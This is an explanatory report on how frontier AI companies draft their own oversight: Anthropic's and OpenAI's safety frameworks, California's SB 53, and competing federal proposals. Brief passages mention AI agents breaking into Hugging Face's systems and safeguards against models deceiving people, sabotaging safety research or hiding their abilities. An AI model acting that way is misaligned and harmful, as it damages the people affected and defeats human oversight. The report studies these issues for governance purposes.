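# How AI companies propose their own oversight, and whether the public trusts it

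## What it means for an industry to design its own oversight

Self-regulation means that an industry writes, applies or enforces the rules for its own conduct, alone or under government supervision. Lawyers, stockbrokers and film studios have all practised some form of it. In 2026 it became central to the American debate over frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, because the companies that train those models (the frontier developers) also wrote leading plans for governing them.

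Three such plans appeared in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed building a national framework out of existing state safety laws and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the plan came out a day after a White House executive order on frontier AI, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed starting with transparency rules and moving to independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026)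 proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee.

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed something close to FARO in April, before Google did, and Google's paper links to his article. By July, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The companies did not all agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

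None of these plans had become law by early December, but Trump and executives of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Several bills were circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had reached no consensus on what a final law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

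### From voluntary promises to statutory regulators

The ways industries have taken part in their own oversight vary widely, mostly in how much legal backing the rules have.

Voluntary commitments are at one end of the range. They are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. American distillers kept liquor advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, under their trade association's code. After Seagram, a large member, broke with the code in 1996 by buying television time, the association dropped the ban before the end of the year. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, sees the same pressure to break commitments among AI developers, because a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model.

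A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose record is contested. It governs brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An SRO can grow out of a voluntary body, as happened with the electricity grid. Utilities founded a reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in the Northeast, and followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and in 2005 Congress authorized mandatory standards. The council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, now writes and enforces them under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

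Government supervision of a self-regulatory body can be tight or loose. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the energy commission can order the grid body to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from the rules of any SRO it oversees. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities statutes and on an agency that approves its work. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise gives self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

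A statutory regulator is a public agency whose powers come from legislation. It may consult the industry, but it makes the decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reviews new drugs and many medical devices before sale, hears outside experts in public advisory committees, and can withdraw a product's authorization. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI and gave the FDA's device regime the top mark for accountability, though the ratings are one author's own. Even so, manufacturers' fees pay for a good part of the agency's reviews.

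The AI plans of 2026 span the whole range. The Accord is a set of promises. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it is not a law and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The FARO would be a self-regulatory organization. Amodei's comparison with aviation belongs near the statutory end, but according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the draft bill Anthropic later shared with lawmakers would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models.

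Any federal plan also has to settle how far it will override state laws on the same subject, which is called federal pre-emption. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for instance, a state may refuse a nuclear plant on economic grounds but may not write its own radiation-safety rules for the reactor. California and New York have passed AI laws ahead of the federal government, requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. A weak federal law with broad pre-emption could therefore leave the public with less protection than it has now.

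That possibility explains much of the anger at Anthropic's draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that pre-emption in AI safety should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and come only with a very strong federal standard. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprinted the statement and answered that the draft had offered no such standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company has since said it will revise the text.

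### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's own gain could sway a judgement they owe to others. In a 2009 report on medical research and practice, the US Institute of Medicine defined it by the circumstances that create this risk, whether or not a biased decision follows. A judge who owns shares in a company therefore has a conflict in that company's lawsuit, and steps aside because of it, even if the ruling would have been fair.

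A frontier developer that tests its own model before release has a conflict of interest. It owes the public an honest reading of the results, but a bad result may cost it months of sales. The conflict remains even if its staff are scrupulous, because outsiders cannot tell a scrupulous test from one that favors the company if the company alone runs it.

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This can happen without bribery. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few large firms while it costs each citizen a few cents, so the firms send experts to hearings that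 few citizens have reason to attend. By including "designed", Stigler recognised that an industry can influence regulation while it is being drafted, before anyone enforces it.

Regulatory capture is easy to allege because almost every rule pleases some company. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore asks anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required, and to show that the rule moved away from that and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry sought this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The book also distinguishes weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation.

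By that standard, nobody can yet show that frontier developers have captured a federal AI statute, because Congress has not passed one. There is evidence of attempts to influence federal AI legislation. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that Anthropic's private draft went beyond what the company had advocated in public. That is relevant to intent and action, but it cannot show that any rule has changed.

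A company that drafts a plan for its own oversight also helps decide which problems that oversight covers. Google's paper limits the FARO to national-security dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves jobs, children's safety, copyright and privacy to existing law and separate, targeted policies. Tech Policy Press objected that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. There is a reasonable case for this division, because a body of weapons and security experts has no special competence in copyright. But a framework from outside the industry, released by Representative Pramila Jayapal in October, focuses mainly on corporate power, which the FARO design barely addresses. Under her framework, AI companies would need a public charter and could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Their boards would include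 a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Writers disagree about which kind of oversight to choose given the risk of regulatory capture. Dickinson sees that risk as a reason to pass few new technology laws and rely on courts and general law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with broad powers. Thomas replies that capture threatens every scheme, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view, and that a self-regulatory organization would at least move their influence into a formal process with public comment. His argument works only if the supervising agency is willing to overrule the industry, which it may not be if it has been captured too.

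### Legitimacy, trust and trustworthiness

Legitimacy is the justified authority to make rules for others. It differs from acceptance, because people may tolerate a rule-maker without legitimacy, out of habit or because they have no alternative, and may resent one who has it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in 1999, identified two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, fair and accountable.

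The case for letting industry write rules rests mainly on the results it is expected to produce. Insiders know how companies train and test their models, and much of that knowledge is secret or unwritten. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which a private body could pay and a government agency in practice could not. He also expects such a body to revise its rules in months. These advantages are real, but for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, nobody can wait for the results before judging the arrangement, and several years without an incident could be due to luck rather than good rules. The arrangement therefore has to be judged more on who had a say and how open the procedure was, and a plan that companies draft in private starts at a disadvantage on both. Public comment, independent directors and a vote in Congress can partly make up for this.

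Trust is a willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is what makes that reliance reasonable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has argued that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, meaning trust in people who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy and, at the same time, distrust something that deserves their trust. After the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, many parents trusted him, and many of them stopped trusting the vaccine, which was safe. By 2003–04, uptake among two-year-olds in England had fallen to about 80 per cent. *The Lancet* later retracted Wakefield's paper.

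Opinion surveys measure how much the public trusts a company's oversight scheme, but they do not measure how strong the scheme is. People may trust a weak scheme or distrust a strong one.

### Five questions for every case

Judging whether an oversight scheme deserves trust requires looking at how it works. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* made a similar point about the FINRA-style proposals, saying that their effectiveness would depend on how they were designed. Five questions cover the most important design choices.

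1. **Who writes the rules, and who can change them?** A company that can rewrite its own promise before a difficult release has not tied its hands.
2. **Who checks that the company follows them?** The checker may be the company's own staff, a private auditor or a public inspector, with more or less access to the models.
3. **Who pays the checker?** The payer may also be able to choose the checker, or to drop one who is too strict.
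4. **Who sees the findings?** A report may stay inside the company, go to a regulator, or reach the public.
5. **Who can stop a release, or punish a breach?** Without such a power, a finding is only advice.

The list overlaps with the view of accountability that Rost takes from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an overseer must be able to observe what someone does, demand a justification and impose consequences. The list's question about payment adds a concern about conflicts of interest.

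All five questions have simple answers for restaurant inspection in New York City. The city's Board of Health, whose members the mayor appoints, writes the health code, and restaurant owners may comment on changes but not vote on them. Health department inspectors arrive unannounced and score each violation in points. The city pays them the same whether a kitchen passes or fails. Since 2010, restaurants have had to post the result as a letter grade where passers-by can see it, and the department publishes the details online. Violations can lead to fines, which the owner may contest at a hearing, and the department can close a kitchen that endangers health.

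Suppose the health code stayed the same, but each restaurant chose and paid its own inspector, who reported confidentially to a restaurant association. The inspectors might be as skilled and honest as before, but a strict one would risk losing the next contract, and diners would have no grade to read before going in.

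## Safety frameworks that companies write, apply and revise themselves

A safety framework is a company's published document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in July 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

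### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Both frameworks follow the same four steps. The company describes a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place. Then someone decides whether to release the model.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers may compare how well people plan such a project with and without the model. For models at this level, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders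 who find a way past the classifiers, and security against model theft.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model is rated Critical, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also cover its development. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

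Testing has become the weakest step. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. By September its clearest tests could no longer detect gains between models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI has also struggled to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats that coding model as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The doubt led to more safeguards in that case, but whenever tests are inconclusive, the decision is left to employees of a company that wants to sell the model.

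### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its board. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers.

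In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers and to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. The Next Web reported that it had not demanded one by September. The Trust cannot veto changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report breaches anonymously. In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company itself judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, though a regulator might have granted the same extension.

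A Safety Advisory Group of senior OpenAI staff makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members belong to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above both and can halt a release. That power has some legal backing because the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

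Outsiders can't easily tell how often the committee uses its power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it may not review all of them. OpenAI also reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a valuable product, but the public has only the company's account of who made the decision and why.

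### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 allowed a release only if the model was sufficiently far below the threshold for stronger protections, or if it had passed the threshold and those protections were in place. The only exception, in a footnote, let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

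Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay under two conditions. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
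- **Every competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to.

If a single careless rival is close behind, neither condition holds and Anthropic has no duty to delay, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said more bluntly that, under the change, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in April it amended the text to make clear that it may.

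GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But several measures it had required of itself became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also reviewed the policy's results since 2023 and reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, but that no consensus had emerged on how dangerous particular models were and governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to achieve some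 of the security needed at higher levels.

Critics accepted much of this diagnosis but still objected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He also thanked the company for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A commenter in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on what others did, it could have said so from the start.

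Anthropic reasonably argues that one company pausing alone may do little for the world if its rivals carry on. But competition already existed in 2023, and the promise to pause was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when competitors made it hard to keep. Competitive pressure also ended the American distillers' advertising code after Seagram broke it.

OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. Its framework states that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The Decoder noted that overall risk must also not increase. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides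 whether it has met them.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. Until May 2026, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has reported that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. That may be right, since saving an expert a week of work is much less alarming than replacing the expert. Even so, Anthropic made the change when its models were close to the old threshold, and no outside body had to agree to it.

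The threshold for automated research has had a similar history. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

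Four months later, Anthropic concluded that it had reached this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, according to a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

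METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

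Reaching the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. At this stage, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models for harmful tendencies and publish the results for outside review. It would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead of its rivals, or if all of them were demonstrably careful.

Some of the softer goals have produced results. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of matching the combined success of all participants in its public reward programme at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic again judged its own success.

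Outside review is more convincing when the reviewer is free to disagree. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR saw non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which leaves open whether the risk was in fact very low. METR could publish its disagreement but could not require Anthropic to change anything.

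In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, outsiders could compare the reported incident with OpenAI's thresholds, but they had no way to obtain a ruling on whether the model had crossed one. Two critics told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this, since its framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical, and the company confirmed that rating in September in *Path to Astra*.

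### How the frameworks became a legal duty

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments spread safety frameworks beyond the companies that invented them. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define when a risk would become intolerable, and the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

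The Seoul commitments made safety frameworks a norm, but they were voluntary, like the White House commitments of 2023. Each company set its own limits, and nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline or published a framework with little substance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory for some companies. It applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and handles risks from using them internally. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

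SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are good enough. A company can also revise its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect.

The documents that carry legal force may also differ from the ones companies are known for. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Calvin has accused Anthropic of being the first to make this split. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports his view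 that the company's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep the documents separate, since a legal document has to follow the statute's definitions. But the separation may let a company advertise broader promises than those it has to answer for in court.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

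In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with that rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

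OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

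OpenAI may well have always intended this reading, and it classified the model as a precaution, which makes deliberate evasion less plausible. The problem is that OpenAI wrote an ambiguous rule and then chose the less demanding reading in a document released with the product. A public agency that had written the same rule could have settled its meaning before the release.

The complaint is an allegation, and only California's attorney general can take such a case to court. Under SB 53, the Midas Project's evidence could support a claim that OpenAI broke the law. Before 2026, the group could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary promise.

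### How independent graders rate the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed grading in December 2025. It assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with Anthropic highest. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

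For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities. The institute is not neutral, since it has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but its ranking broadly agrees with SaferAI's.

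Both gradings predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they are not scores for its present policy. SaferAI's percentages also depend on how its researchers chose and weighted the criteria, and they measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Rost still offers a reason to grade these documents strictly. Of the six arrangements he compared, the companies' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, yet they were the ones governing the most capable systems.

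### What legal force adds to a self-written rule

The strongest argument for SB 53's approach is that lawmakers do not yet know which tests and safeguards work. A detailed statute could have required companies to keep using the methods of 2025, and Anthropic's tests became outdated within months. Requiring companies to publish their methods lets outsiders compare those methods and makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a promise.

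A duty to obey their own rules gives companies a reason to write loose ones. It is much harder to catch a developer breaking a promise to make a "strong argument" than a promise to use a particular safeguard. Anthropic's policy has moved from lists of required controls towards arguments for safety. SB 53 does nothing to reverse this trend, but it cannot fully explain it. Anthropic began loosening its specifications in October 2024, a year before California passed the law, and says that fixed lists proved too rigid.

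California has used this approach before. Since 2004, its Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it, but it places few limits on what the policy may allow. Many companies wrote long, permissive policies that few people read. Officials could enforce those policies, but Californians gained general rights to see and delete their data only through a second law, passed in 2018.

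SB 53 therefore protects against dishonesty better than no law would, but it protects much less against danger, because a company can comply by openly adopting a poor framework and following it. Comparing SB 53 with no law also assumes that nothing stronger was available.

A law can set a safety goal and let companies choose how to meet it. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as roughly one chance in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer chooses the design and does most of the analysis, but it cannot change that limit. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from a frontier model nearly that precisely. Lawmakers could still set a limit in words, such as the level of help with a biological weapon that no released model may give, and require the company to convince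 an outsider that its model stays below that limit.

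## OpenAI's and Anthropic's drafts for a federal AI law

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) followed eight days later with its *Advanced AI Framework*, released with Amodei's essay on aviation-style regulation. Both documents set out what Congress should put into a law, but neither contains the text of a bill. The draft bill that later drew much anger at Anthropic is a separate text.

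Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, released its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. The plan is useful for comparison because no developer wrote it, although ARI has some contact with Anthropic. Amodei thanks ARI's co-founder, Brad Carson, for comments on drafts of his essay.

In the table below, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

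| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figure given | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | At least 10²⁶ operations, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation |
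| Who tests | CAISI before public release, plus private auditors and assessors | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
| Power to stop a release | None | A range of options for Congress | Emergency orders, which lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", no amounts | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Penalties under the statute, no amounts |
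| State laws | Overridden where they cover the same risks | Overridden only in narrow areas, and only by a strict federal law | States may set tougher rules |

### Who and what the rules would cover

Anthropic's and ARI's thresholds would cover different companies. A large firm that earned $600 million from AI and used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train its best model would fall under Anthropic's rules but not ARI's. A start-up with little revenue that spent $200 million on a model trained with four times as many operations would fall under ARI's rules but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small firms even when they train very powerful models. Both plans allow a later switch to thresholds based on what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

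OpenAI says that safety rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law", but it leaves blank the threshold at which they would apply. Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security + Technology, compares its audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete with the leaders. Whether these requirements are fair depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and tests.

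Khan also calls the narrow definition of safety the most consequential choice in the document. The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which account for most existing AI regulation and much of its cost to companies. She finds the choice defensible and convenient. But ARI chose nearly the same scope, adding only manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states. A narrow scope is therefore weak evidence that a company is protecting itself.

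The plans differ more over models that a company uses only in-house. ARI would apply its standards and examinations to them in full. Anthropic would have developers discuss in-house models in a public risk report every six months if those models were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. OpenAI would have private assessors review them periodically, but the government test it proposes would apply only before public release. Its proposed duty to report safety incidents would cover only "deployed models", so a company might not have to report a serious accident during its own testing.

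### Who tests, and who chooses the tester

OpenAI's plan has three kinds of checks. CAISI would test the most capable models before release, but only once it had enough expertise and staff. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the rules, including its own safety framework. Private assessors certified by CAISI would examine progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

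Khan objects that the company would choose and pay the auditor. She also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many products for officials to examine. But there are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess those directly, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

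Anthropic's plan would give its evaluator considerable freedom and real power over Anthropic itself. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets but could otherwise criticise the developer in public, as METR has already done with Anthropic.

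The developer would still pick the evaluator, at least at first. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them through a common fund. Anthropic offers these ideas as suggestions to policymakers, but it firmly recommends requiring developers to engage an evaluator.

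ARI would start with government examiners, some of whom would supervise each developer continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. Private examiners could join only after an official had certified that enough qualified ones existed. Their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its income from a single developer. Recruiting government examiners would be difficult because agencies can rarely match industry pay for AI engineers. ARI proposes special pay rules, like those of a national laboratory, but gives no budget.

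### Whether the government could stop a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide how to proceed. CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only two in time, the third model could be released without a completed government test.

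Khan acknowledges a legitimate reason to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. But the weakness matters most for the worst dangers, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a biological attack. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model. Until 2026 he had supported little more than transparency rules, arguing that early laws might target the wrong risks. He changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much AI could do in cyberattacks.

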